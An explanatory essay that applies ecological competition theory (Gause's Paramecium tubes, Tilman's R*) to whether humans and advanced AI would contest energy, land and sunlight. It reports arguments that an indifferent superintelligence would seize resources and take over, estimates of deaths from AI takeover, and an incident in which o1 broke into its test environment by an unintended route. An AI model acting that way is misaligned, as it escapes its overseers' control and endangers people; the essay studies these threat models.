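# Which limiting resources humans and advanced AI would contest

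## When a shared resource leads to exclusion

Competitive exclusion is the loss of one population because another, limited by the same resource, keeps that resource too scarce for it. Ecologists developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century to explain why very similar species seldom share a habitat for long. Two populations can need the same resource without either displacing the other if something else stops their growth first. Some writers on artificial intelligence reason similarly about people but overlook this condition. They argue that because humans and AI systems both need energy, land, water and materials, a sufficiently capable AI, which on one view would want everything, would end up with what people live on. For humans and advanced AI, the question is therefore whether there is a resource that both require, that is scarce for both, and that both would draw from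 the same place at the same time.

### Gause's tubes

The standard experiments come from Georgy Gause, a Moscow biologist, who described them in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond animal that eats bacteria, in glass tubes with 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution. Each tube started with 20 individuals of one species, or with 20 of each. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge to sink the animals, drew off the old liquid, and added fresh liquid with a fixed dose of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of the culture each day for counting and did not return it, so both species steadily lost animals on top of natural deaths. The series ran for 25 days at 26°C.

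Each species grown alone multiplied until its population levelled off. In the shared tubes, both *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* multiplied for about a week, and then *P. caudatum* began to decline. In further runs, one species always eventually displaced the other completely.

In a cleaner version of the experiment, Gause adjusted the acidity to suit the animals and cut the dose of bacteria, so that food would run out well before waste products built up. Because the two species differ in size, Gause compared their total volumes. On the smaller ration, *P. aurelia* living alone levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64, which means that a unit of *P. caudatum* used 105/64, or 1.64, times as much food. On the fifth day of the mixed culture there were about 25 units of *P. caudatum* and 65 of *P. aurelia*. Measured in units of *P. aurelia*, the total was 25 × 1.64 + 65 = 106,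 almost exactly what the tube could feed. From then on, no animal could multiply except on food that another would have eaten. Each day's sample removed a tenth of both species, and *P. aurelia*, which bred faster (a growth coefficient of 1.12 against 0.79), took a larger share of the freed food than it had held before. Repeated daily, this was enough for *P. aurelia* to displace *P. caudatum*, though neither species attacked the other.

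It was much less certain which species would win than that one of them would. The bacterium in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. *P. caudatum* grew faster without the waste, but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better, so either could win depending on which ability mattered more in the tube. Biologists have since run many similar bottle experiments with flour beetles, fruit flies, yeast and plants. According to the University of Michigan's lecture notes *Competition and Resource Scarcity*, one species usually wins and the other disappears.

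Gause's *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936) also describes two species that coexisted, in tubes with a mixed diet of bacteria and yeast. The bacteria hung in the upper liquid and the yeast settled on the bottom. *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria and *P. bursaria* made better use of the yeast, although either could live anywhere in the tube. The two species formed a stable mixture. When something upset their proportions, competition restored them, as long as the wastes of one species had not built up enough to harm the other. Textbooks describe this slightly differently. The caption of Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, for example, names *P. caudatum* as the bacteria-eater. That version is tidier because the same species dies out beside one competitor and survives beside another, but the argument is the same with either species.

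The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the principle its best-known wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960): "complete competitors cannot coexist". Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "complete". *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* competed in one small tube, partly for the same food, but the overlap was not enough to eliminate either species.

### Needing a resource and being limited by it

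A resource is limiting if more of it would raise a population's growth and less would lower it. Researchers can test this by changing the supply. When Gause doubled the bacteria, the volume of *P. caudatum* rose from 64 to 137 and that of *P. aurelia* from 105 to 195, so bacteria limited both. The animals also needed water, but adding water without adding bacteria would not have fed more of them.

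Gause's experiments with yeast show that a population can need a resource without being limited by it. Two species of yeast needed the same sugar, but growth stopped while there was still sugar in the tube, because the alcohol they gave off as waste had reached about 1.5 per cent and was killing the young buds. More sugar would not have helped either species. A shared capacity to absorb waste can thus limit two populations just as a shared food can, and the species that produces waste faster uses more of that capacity. In these tubes, one yeast produced a little over twice as much alcohol as the other for each unit of its own volume.

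The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had made a similar distinction decades earlier, in a passage that Gause quotes. Boltzmann thought living things struggle over usable energy, which becomes available as heat passes from the hot sun to the cold earth, rather than over basic substances, which are plentiful in air, water and soil. This is too strong as a general claim about life, since many organisms run out of some mineral long before they run out of light. But it rightly separates plentiful resources from contested ones, and it makes energy the first candidate for a resource that humans and advanced AI would contest.

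Whether a resource limits a population also depends on how much its competitors leave. A resource that is abundant today can become limiting once a competitor has used enough of it, so we can't tell what people would be short of alongside a much larger AI industry just from what they are short of now. How a resource is renewed matters too. Macmillan's *Competition occurs when individuals experience limited resources*, a textbook chapter, contrasts sunlight, which keeps arriving, with space on a rocky shore, which opens up only when an occupant leaves or dies. Arriving first is therefore a large advantage in competition for space. When a resource is supplied from outside, like dead leaves falling into a stream, consumers can reduce the amount available but not the rate at which more arrives.

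### The level at which a population can just hold on

The American ecologist David Tilman restated competition in terms of the resource itself. Let R be the amount of a resource that is available. A simple model gives each population the following growth per head:

growth = rR/(K + R) − m

Here r is the fastest rate at which the population can multiply when the resource is unlimited. K is the amount of the resource at which it multiplies at half that rate, so a low K means that it copes well with scarcity. The last term, m, is the rate at which it loses members. A population holds steady when growth is zero:

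rR = m(K + R)

R(r − m) = mK

R* = mK/(r − m)

R* is the lowest level of the resource at which the population can maintain itself. The population grows above R* and declines below it. The formula requires r to be larger than m; otherwise the population shrinks however much of the resource there is.

Two populations, A and B, both have r = 1 and m = 0.5, but A has K = 2 and B has K = 1. This gives A an R* of 0.5 × 2/0.5 = 2 and B an R* of 1. On its own, A multiplies until it has reduced the resource to 2. If a few members of B then arrive, they grow at 2/3 − 0.5, or about 0.17 per unit of time, and pull the resource below 2, so A starts to shrink. B keeps growing until the resource reaches 1, where A grows at 1/3 − 0.5, or about −0.17. At that rate, A halves roughly every four units of time and falls to a thousandth of its numbers after about 41. If B is there first, A can never establish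 itself.

The total supply does not appear in the formula, so doubling it increases the winning population but leaves the same amount for the loser. "There is plenty for everyone" is therefore a good answer only if something else stops the competitor's expansion before scarcity does.

A population can grow faster when the resource is plentiful and still lose. At a resource level of 20, a population with r = 2, K = 6 and m = 0.5 grows more than twice as fast as the K = 1 population, but it eventually loses because its R* is 2 and the other's is 1. Higher losses can change the winner. If a keeper removed members of the K = 1 population so that its m rose from 0.5 to 0.75, its R* would increase from 1 to 3 and the other population would win.

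One can apply the model to AI by treating working computers as the population, new construction as its growth, and wear and breakdown as its losses. The model fits people more loosely. In rich countries more food does not lead to more births, so for humans the relevant part of the model is what happens below R*, where people can no longer keep themselves alive. The model also assumes that each population expands whenever it can.

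### Two limiting resources

Two populations that need the same two resources can coexist under conditions that Tilman worked out. The invented figures below illustrate these conditions for two kinds of algae that need phosphate and silicate and grow only as fast as the scarcer of the two allows.

| | Lowest phosphate it can live on | Lowest silicate it can live on | Silicate used per unit of phosphate |
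|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Population B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the water would hold 13 units of phosphate and 24 of silicate if nothing lived in it. If A lives there alone, it draws silicate down to 4. That takes 20 units of silicate and therefore 5 of phosphate, which leaves phosphate at 8. B needs only 3 units of phosphate and 2 of silicate, so a few cells of B added to this water would multiply. If B lives there alone, it draws phosphate down to 3, using 10 units of each nutrient and leaving silicate at 14. A needs only 1 unit of phosphate and 4 of silicate, so a few cells of A would multiply there too. Since each can increase when it is rare, neither excludes the other. Together they bring the water to 3 units of phosphate and 4 of silicate.

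At that point silicate limits A and phosphate limits B, which meets the first condition, that a different resource must limit each population. The second condition is that each population must use relatively more of the resource that limits it. A uses four units of silicate for every unit of phosphate, so when A becomes too numerous, it mainly depletes silicate and slows its own growth more than B's. If the two consumption patterns were swapped, the mixture would be unstable. Each population would mainly deplete the resource that limited the other, and whichever had a head start would win.

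For both populations to persist, the ratio of silicate to phosphate in the supply must also lie between the ratios in which they consume the two. Above the shared resting point of 3 units of phosphate and 4 of silicate, the water supplies another 10 units of phosphate and 20 of silicate. That is a ratio of 2, which lies between B's consumption ratio of 1 and A's of 4. If the silicate supply rises from 24 to 54, silicate no longer limits either population. A then draws phosphate down to 1, and B, which needs 3, dies out. If the silicate supply instead falls to 9, B draws silicate down to 2, which is too little for A to survive.

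Tilman tested the theory on two diatoms, microscopic algae that build glassy shells from silicate. In 76 long-term experiments, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana* grew together across a range of nutrient supplies. *Asterionella* outcompeted *Cyclotella* where phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won where silicate limited both. The two coexisted where silicate limited *Asterionella* and phosphate limited *Cyclotella*. The theory predicted this pattern from measurements of how each species took up and used the nutrients. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) state the general claim that the ratio in which limiting resources are supplied determines which species survive, and they list further controlled tests on bacteria, zooplankton and land plants. Larger organisms have been tested less, partly because it is hard to make a single resource limit a large animal. Applying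 the theory to humans therefore extends it well beyond the cases that best support it.

*Paramecium bursaria* carries green algae inside its body that make sugars from light, giving it a food source its rivals lack. In *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, *P. bursaria* with its algae coexisted with another species that eats bacteria. When the experimenters removed the algae, competitive exclusion followed. The R* of each species, measured on its own, had predicted both results.

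Ecologists call it partitioning when populations coexist by using different resources, places or times. In their models, the number of populations coexisting at a steady state cannot exceed the number of limiting resources.

### Interference, and conditions that never settle

In every case so far, one population lost out because a rival consumed a resource it needed, which is called exploitation competition. In interference competition, one population harms another directly, by attacking it or blocking its access to a resource.

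Gause's 1936 review discusses glass plates sunk in a lake near Moscow, where the small organisms that filled the plates interfered mildly with one another. Larger patches of one alga pushed young patches off the glass or grew over them. *Vorticella*, a single-celled animal that strains particles out of passing water, flourished at first but declined after thread-like algae spread around it. The algae blocked the current that brought its food, though they didn't eat the food themselves, and *Vorticella* recovered when they died back in autumn. Joseph Connell's barnacles are the usual textbook case. *Balanus* crowds *Chthamalus* off the lower shore, and *Chthamalus* survives higher up because it tolerates drying out better. Goldar (2021), a teaching handout, describes the general pattern Connell proposed, in which other species usually set the lower limit of a shore animal's range and physical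 conditions set the upper one.

Interference can also be chemical. Gause suspected this in some of the *Paramecium* tubes, and *Ingredients for protist coexistence* supports his suspicion. One competitor's numbers swung widely when it lived alongside *P. bursaria*, which is consistent with the effect of liquid that *P. bursaria* had lived in.

The R* rule does not account for interference. A population that could live on less of a resource may still lose to one that can block its access, and an inefficient population may last a long time if it can keep others out. Interference can also happen when there is no present shortage. So if humans and AI have no limiting resource in common, that would answer the argument from exploitation but would not rule out conflict. If they do share one, we would still not know who gets it.

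In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out a different kind of gap in the theory, which he called the "paradox of the plankton". Many species of algae live together in open, well-mixed water, all depending on light and the same few nutrients. In summer those nutrients are often so scarce that competition should be severe and eliminate most of the species.

Hutchinson suggested that the water changes too often for one species to exclude the others, because exclusion takes time and the advantage can pass to another species before it is complete. In the experiments reported in *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient*, *Asterionella* displaced another diatom, *Synedra*, below 20°C, and *Synedra* displaced *Asterionella* above it. A lake that warms past 20°C each summer and cools again each autumn could keep reversing the advantage before either species died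 out. Later research confirmed that changes in the weather can allow many species to coexist. In other conditions, competition can matter little. In *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Savile (1960) objected that in the Arctic the harsh physical environment often overrides competition, and that closely related plants with extremely similar requirements frequently grow side by side.

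Fluctuating conditions save a population from exclusion only if it gains enough in good periods to make up for the bad ones. Seasons recur, but an industry that grows every year changes conditions in one direction, so it gives no population recurring good periods.

### What a body needs and what a computer needs

The table lists requirements only. Whether any of them is limiting is a separate matter.

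| | Human body | Computing system |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, and so mostly sunlight on cropland and pasture | Electricity from any source |
| Water | Fresh water for drinking and for growing food | Water for chip-making and, in some designs, for cooling |
| Air | Oxygen | None, though many systems use air for cooling |
| Temperature | A narrow range | A wider range, and a way to get rid of heat |
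| Materials | Carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus and other nutrients | Silicon, copper and other metals |
| Space | Farmland and homes | Sites for machines, power plants and factories, fertile or not |
| Replacement | Births, and years of care | Factories that make chips and other parts |

Few rows show people and computers using the same resource in the same form. The overlap is mostly in the inputs used to produce what each consumes. For example, the same hectare and the same sunlight could be used to grow wheat for people or to generate solar electricity for computers.

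How much that overlap matters depends on how large the AI industry is and who decides when it grows, which differ across three stages. In the first, the present-day AI industry, people own and run the data centres. Companies add computers when they expect to earn money from them, and any contest over a resource is ultimately between people. In the second, Earth-bound expansion, a largely autonomous AI industry grows on Earth. Tilman's model applies most directly here, because the industry might keep expanding until its own shortages stopped it, while sharing the planet's resources and sunlight with people. In the third, expansion into space, an AI industry draws most of its energy and matter from beyond Earth. Its main supplies would then be ones that people are not using, apart from whatever it took from Earth to get there.

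## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would contest everything

Some writers expect people to be no safer once AI industry has spread into space. They think a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, would use the Sun and the other planets and also take the resources people need to live. They have in mind an indifferent AI, which neither values nor hates humans and acts only for other ends. The best-known of these writers are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California.

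In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers people who suppose that an indifferent superintelligence would mine asteroids and leave Earth alone because Earth holds so little of the available energy. He argues that it could harvest the asteroids, the Sun and the living things on Earth, and would have a reason to harvest each as long as it gained more energy than it spent, even if the gain was small and one-off, as it would be for living things. He recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

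### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) that goal-seeking systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess-playing robot. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Getting more computers and money would therefore become subgoals, although its makers gave it no goal except chess.

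The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalises the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Matter and energy would still help it calculate more digits, just as they would help another AI make more paperclips. With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems, defences or simulated worlds, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

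Acquiring more resources would also become easy. Once an AI could build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that copy themselves from materials they find, a single successful launch would be enough to obtain a large part of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each addition helped only a little. Bostrom applies this even to an AI that cared only about its home planet. It could use the rest of the universe to compute better ways of arranging that planet and to build stronger defences around it.

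He attaches conditions that popular versions of the argument often leave out. An agent that lacks the technology to expand efficiently may have better uses for its resources. If rivals of similar strength already hold the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. His conclusion therefore applies most directly to a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

### Whether demand would ever stop

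Many desires can be fully satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land stockpiles oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would probably have many goals, and that one goal without a limit would be enough to make it want all the resources it could get. Even if one nuclear power station met all its other goals, the AI would still prefer to spend the rest of the universe on the unlimited one. An AI might also keep using resources for a goal that can be completed. If it wanted only to paint one car red, it could go on making sure that the car was red and building defences against anyone who might repaint it.

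Bostrom had made a similar point about an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It would make them and then keep counting them, because each count would slightly raise its confidence that it had succeeded. But he adds that this holds only if the AI loses nothing that matters to it by acquiring the extra resources. Suppose that the chance of a mistake starts at one in a million, that each check halves it, and that the AI counts each check as a loss of one trillionth of the value of reaching its goal. The nineteenth check lowers the chance of a mistake by about two trillionths and is worth making. The twentieth lowers it by slightly less than one trillionth, so the AI stops. A very slight reluctance to use resources would therefore restrain an AI whose goal was almost complete, but not one whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

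In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason for expecting AI of the second kind. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another, because companies profit from systems that persist with hard problems. His example is o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI tested on breaking into computer systems. In one test, the program o1 was meant to attack had failed to start. The model found an unintended way into the system running the test and started the program itself, with a command that revealed the answer. This is good evidence that training for difficult tasks produces persistence, including by routes the testers did not intend. It is weaker evidence of unlimited demand for resources, since o1 used its extra access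 to finish one task.

He also argues that modest goals would be unstable. An AI content with a "good enough" result could build a successor that aimed for the best possible one, since the successor's result would also be good enough. This shows that the AI would have no objection to building such a successor, but it would still need a reason to do so.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical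 theorems about power-seeking establish that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He adds that current language models understand moral instructions far better than the simple systems in the usual examples of AI gone wrong. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a refusal in conversation is only modest evidence of how a much more capable system would act. An indifferent AI also lacks, by definition, the concerns that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, so his objection counts more against the prediction that AI will be indifferent than against the claim that an indifferent AI would take everything.

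In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the inference. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should give it no better than even odds of choosing to acquire resources. One critic replied that his models include no actions like acquiring resources, such as gathering means now for use later, so they can't settle whether such an agent would do so.

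Some unwanted AI goals may take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying them, because refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. That advice suits a period in which people still control what AI systems receive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a later period, even an AI with limited wants would endanger people. An AI that wanted only one galaxy would still want a vast amount, and it would start on Earth, where the simplest way to reach that galaxy might be to use up the planet's resources first.

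### The sunlight example

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion and will not give a stranger $77. That $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as the sunlight that falls on Earth is of the Sun's total output. Yudkowsky imagines that a superintelligence has surrounded the Sun with collectors, known as a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm. He argues that the AI would give up only a tiny share of its energy by leaving Earth its light, but that this alone gives it no reason to do so. Arnault may still give some money away, but the size of a fortune does not explain why its owner would spend part of it on a goal the owner doesn't have. Yudkowsky also rejects the reply that people could buy the sunlight with their work.

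The proportion is easy to check. Earth intercepts light over a disc with a radius of 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, at a distance where sunlight has spread over a sphere with a radius of 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres:

Earth's share = π(6.37 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.496 × 10¹¹)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, a little under half a billionth. Eight billion human bodies running on 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of what Earth receives. If the Sun's output were Arnault's fortune, those 800 gigawatts would be roughly a thirtieth of a cent. Growing food outdoors takes much more energy than that because crops store only a small part of the light that reaches them. Even so, an AI that wanted to keep people alive would not have to preserve all of Earth's sunlight.

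A hole in the sphere of collectors would cost more than Yudkowsky's figure, because the Sun is not a point. Light reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, which is over a hundred times as wide as Earth. Together these rays fill a beam that narrows from the Sun's radius, 6.96 × 10⁸ metres, to Earth's. Suppose the collectors form an opaque shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun, 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres, which is 0.387 of the way to Earth. There the beam still has a radius of:

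0.613 × 6.96 × 10⁸ + 0.387 × 6.37 × 10⁶ = 4.29 × 10⁸ metres

The shell has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. A round gap just large enough for the beam takes up this share of it:

π(4.29 × 10⁸)² / (4.21 × 10²²) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. A hole with half a billionth of the shell's area would let people on Earth see just a small patch of the Sun and give them about one thirty-thousandth of their usual light.

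The gap would also have to follow Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days, so each would have to turn edge-on as it crossed the line between Sun and Earth. The alternative is to leave a permanent ring open all the way round, twice as wide as the beam's radius:

(2π × 5.79 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 4.29 × 10⁸) / (4.21 × 10²²) = 0.0074

| Way of keeping Earth lit | Share of the Sun's output given up | Same share of $170 billion |
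|---|---|---|
| Collect all the light and beam Earth's part back without losses | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Moving gap | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Permanent open ring | 0.74 per cent | $1.3 billion |

Nearly all the light that passed through the gap or the ring would miss Earth, and more collectors beyond Earth's orbit could recover most of it. Still, the amount of sunlight an AI would give up to spare Earth's share varies more than ten-million-fold with the method. Yudkowsky's $77 figure is right only for an AI that makes the effort to send the light back.

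### Taking Mercury apart

Building the collectors would take a planet's worth of material. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how quickly automated machinery could dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors. They assumed that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch back to Mercury as useful power
- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface
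- a tenth of the available energy goes into launching material, and the rest into processing it or into losses
- it takes five years to turn material into collectors and place them in orbit
- half of the planet's material is suitable

On these assumptions Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

A rough calculation shows why construction would go so fast. A square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance catches about 9 gigawatts. A third of that is usable, and a tenth of the usable power, 0.3 gigawatts, goes into launching material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so this launches 33 kilograms a second, or about 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for about 670 square kilometres. At 670-fold growth every five years, six cycles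 would cover the whole sphere. Shortening the five-year delay would therefore shorten the whole project almost in proportion. Earth would keep most of its light until near the end and then lose it within a few years.

The estimate is meant as an exercise in what known physics allows, not as a forecast. A pseudonymous blogger, thequantummilkman, found a serious problem with it in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Near the end of the disassembly, a large part of the Sun's power would be going to Mercury. If all of that power arrived and turned to heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. The machinery would reach its heat limit after about two decades, and keeping it solid would add decades to millennia to the remaining work. Much lighter collectors, or mining asteroids as well,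 might avoid this problem. The delay would matter enormously to the generations alive in the meantime, but it would not give an indifferent AI a reason to stop.

### What sparing people would cost

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, accepts much of this. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he agrees that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he doubts that they would have no motive at all, because acting on even a very weak one would take so few resources. He thinks that moving people into shelters, or otherwise keeping them alive, would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. During the delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach, which would matter to an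 AI patient enough to value them. Greenblatt estimates this loss at well under a billionth of long-run resources.

By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes leaving now at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion bright galaxies, the farthest now 13.3 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit closer by at most one light-year, so the volume within reach shrinks by at most about 3/(13.3 billion), or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is roughly one galaxy in four billion.

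The shape of the gap in the shell hardly matters on this scale. In Armstrong and Sandberg's most energy-intensive case for small probes, the launch takes six hours of the swarm's full output, and leaving the permanent ring open would prolong it by less than three minutes. The ring would matter much more to an AI that mainly wanted to use the Sun itself, or that cared little about the far future.

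The motive to keep people alive might come from the AI itself or from others who would reward it for doing so, such as aliens it expected to meet or distant agents whose choices it could predict without ever contacting them. Greenblatt thought a small motive from at least one of these sources was about 85 per cent likely, with a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing other AIs. These estimates together imply a chance of roughly 70 per cent that a small motive exists and protects people from industrial expansion.

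Greenblatt's overall estimates assume that misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts flagrantly against its developers' intentions, has already taken effectively all power. He expects about half of the people then living to die, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. Most of the extinction risk, 15 points, comes from industrial expansion. He adds about 4 points for AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5 for killing during the takeover itself. If extinction does not happen, he still expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points (0.75 × 35) to the 25 and brings the total to about half. These are one person's guesses, and he calls the notes low-effort. In a later comment he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 to perhaps 35 per cent.

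Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar case in his reply to Soares. He estimated that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources by killing everyone, and noted that humanity would gladly spend a trillionth of its own resources, about $100 a year, on all sorts of causes. He concluded that tiny preferences for or against people would matter more than the resources. He thought wars between AIs were the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because a few days' head start can decide a war even when it adds almost nothing to the total. Soares replied that his own post dealt only with an utterly indifferent AI. He considered whether AI would care slightly to be a separate question, and was pessimistic about that too.

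### Whether a slight preference earns a slight share

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of a fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is still several galaxies, and an AI that slightly preferred a world with people in it might have a much stronger preference for another galaxy.

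Greenblatt answered that by caring he meant being willing to use a small fraction of whatever one turns out to have. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not save people. But humans often care in the way he meant. He thinks even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Having more resources affects the two kinds of motive differently. Suppose an AI values every galaxy equally and values humanity's survival at a tenth of a galaxy. If sparing people means giving up one galaxy, it will refuse, whether it can reach a thousand galaxies or four billion. An AI that sets aside a billionth of its resources for people could not give up a whole galaxy if it could reach only a thousand, but could if it could reach four billion. An AI that valued each additional galaxy less than the last would also become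 more willing to give one up as it gained more. So the abundance of space helps people only if the AI has one of these last two motives.

Other commenters doubted that a superintelligence would set aside even a small share of its resources for people. One thought that giving fixed shares to minor causes was a human habit that would handicap a very capable mind. Another pointed out that people might be only one of an enormous number of things with an equally small claim. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that behaves kindly 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent kind, and need not leave people a respectable share of anything. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He relied more on bargains in which others would compensate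 the AI for doing so. He thought these about 75 per cent likely to provide enough incentive, provided that the AI took such bargains seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. No experiment has yet shown what motives a superintelligence would have, so the disagreement rests mostly on intuitions about how training shapes goals.

### Taking by force and using up

The argument for a complete contest therefore assumes an AI with unlimited demand, the power to take what it wants, and no sufficient motive to spare people. Unlimited demand makes every useful resource a limiting one for the AI, because more would always help. This premise is the easiest to drop, since an AI with limited demand could still destroy people's surroundings while meeting it. Without the power to take, the AI would have to bargain or fight for resources. The works discussed here mostly assume that the AI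 has this power. Greenblatt includes it in his definition of takeover, and Bostrom's account of unlimited expansion starts with an AI that no rival can resist.

Most of the harm in these scenarios is interference competition, which Tilman's R* does not describe. R* predicts which population wins when several draw down a common supply. A shell around the Sun would catch the light before plants on Earth could compete for it, much as the algae in Gause's lake cut *Vorticella* off from the current that carried its food. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors waste two-thirds of what they catch, but Earth would be just as dark behind them as behind perfectly efficient ones. A brighter Sun wouldn't help either, as long as the shell stayed closed.

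An AI might also attack people even if no resource were scarce. Soares gives a separate reason to expect this: people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might find it easier to remove them than to guard against a rival. Christiano thinks that a very powerful AI would need only a negligible share of its resources to guard against people, and that the danger is greater while AI is still weak enough for people to threaten it.

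## The view that humans and AI would settle in different places

On a more hopeful view, AI industry would use enormous amounts of sunlight and metal, but most of both is found where people don't live. AI systems might fill the deserts, then move into orbit and beyond, leaving people most of the land they use now. In ecological terms, this would be partitioning by place.

### The treeline

The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi makes this case in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay he wrote with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He starts from Gause's work and treats AI systems as an evolving population. Developers copy and vary model weights and training methods, and the versions that perform well become templates for the next. People still do most of the selecting, but their share shrinks as AI systems generate one another's training data and grade one another's work. AI systems don't need to want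 to survive for this to happen, just as bacteria evolve without wanting to survive.

Bardi expects AI to beat people in any contest for a resource that both need. He thinks AI would run mainly on solar power, while people use most of their land to grow food, so the two would compete for sunlit land. He doubts this would reach the extreme case, in which panels cover the planet and nothing living survives. Trees shade out grass where both grow well, but grass still covers the high slopes where trees can't live, and a similar line might separate people from AI. Solar panels do best in flat, dry, sunny places like the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia, where few people have ever lived. They do worse in wet tropical forests, monsoon belts, cloudy maritime regions and latitudes above about 60°. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

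He thinks the contest for land would be temporary, because space offers much more sunlight. AI systems would live mostly in a ring of satellites, supplied with minerals from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids. They might keep some equatorial land to power the mining of metals that are rare in space. People would have the temperate and polar regions, but their standard of living would be lower than today's. With the good ores gone, they would recycle the ruins of their old cities, perhaps return to farming, and decline in number.

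Bardi compares 1,360 watts per square metre in space with about 200 at the best sites on Earth. The first figure is right for a panel in an orbit where it always faces the Sun, but a satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends about a third of its time in Earth's shadow. Bardi describes the 200 watts as what remains "after all losses", but it must be sunlight rather than electricity, because a panel converts only about a fifth of the sunlight it receives. That is too low for the best sites, since the sunniest deserts receive about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, an average of 285 watts.

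| Place | Average sunlight (W/m²) | Sunlight in space as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Sunniest deserts | 285 | 4.8 |
| Bardi's figure for the best sites | 200 | 6.8 |
| Central Amazon | about 200 | 6.8 |
| Germany | about 125 | 11 |
| Britain | about 110 | 12 |

Bardi then raises the ratio from about 7 to an "effective" 10 or 15 without showing how, even though he had already subtracted losses. A ratio that high fits northern Europe, but an AI would weigh orbit against a desert, where the ratio is closer to 5.

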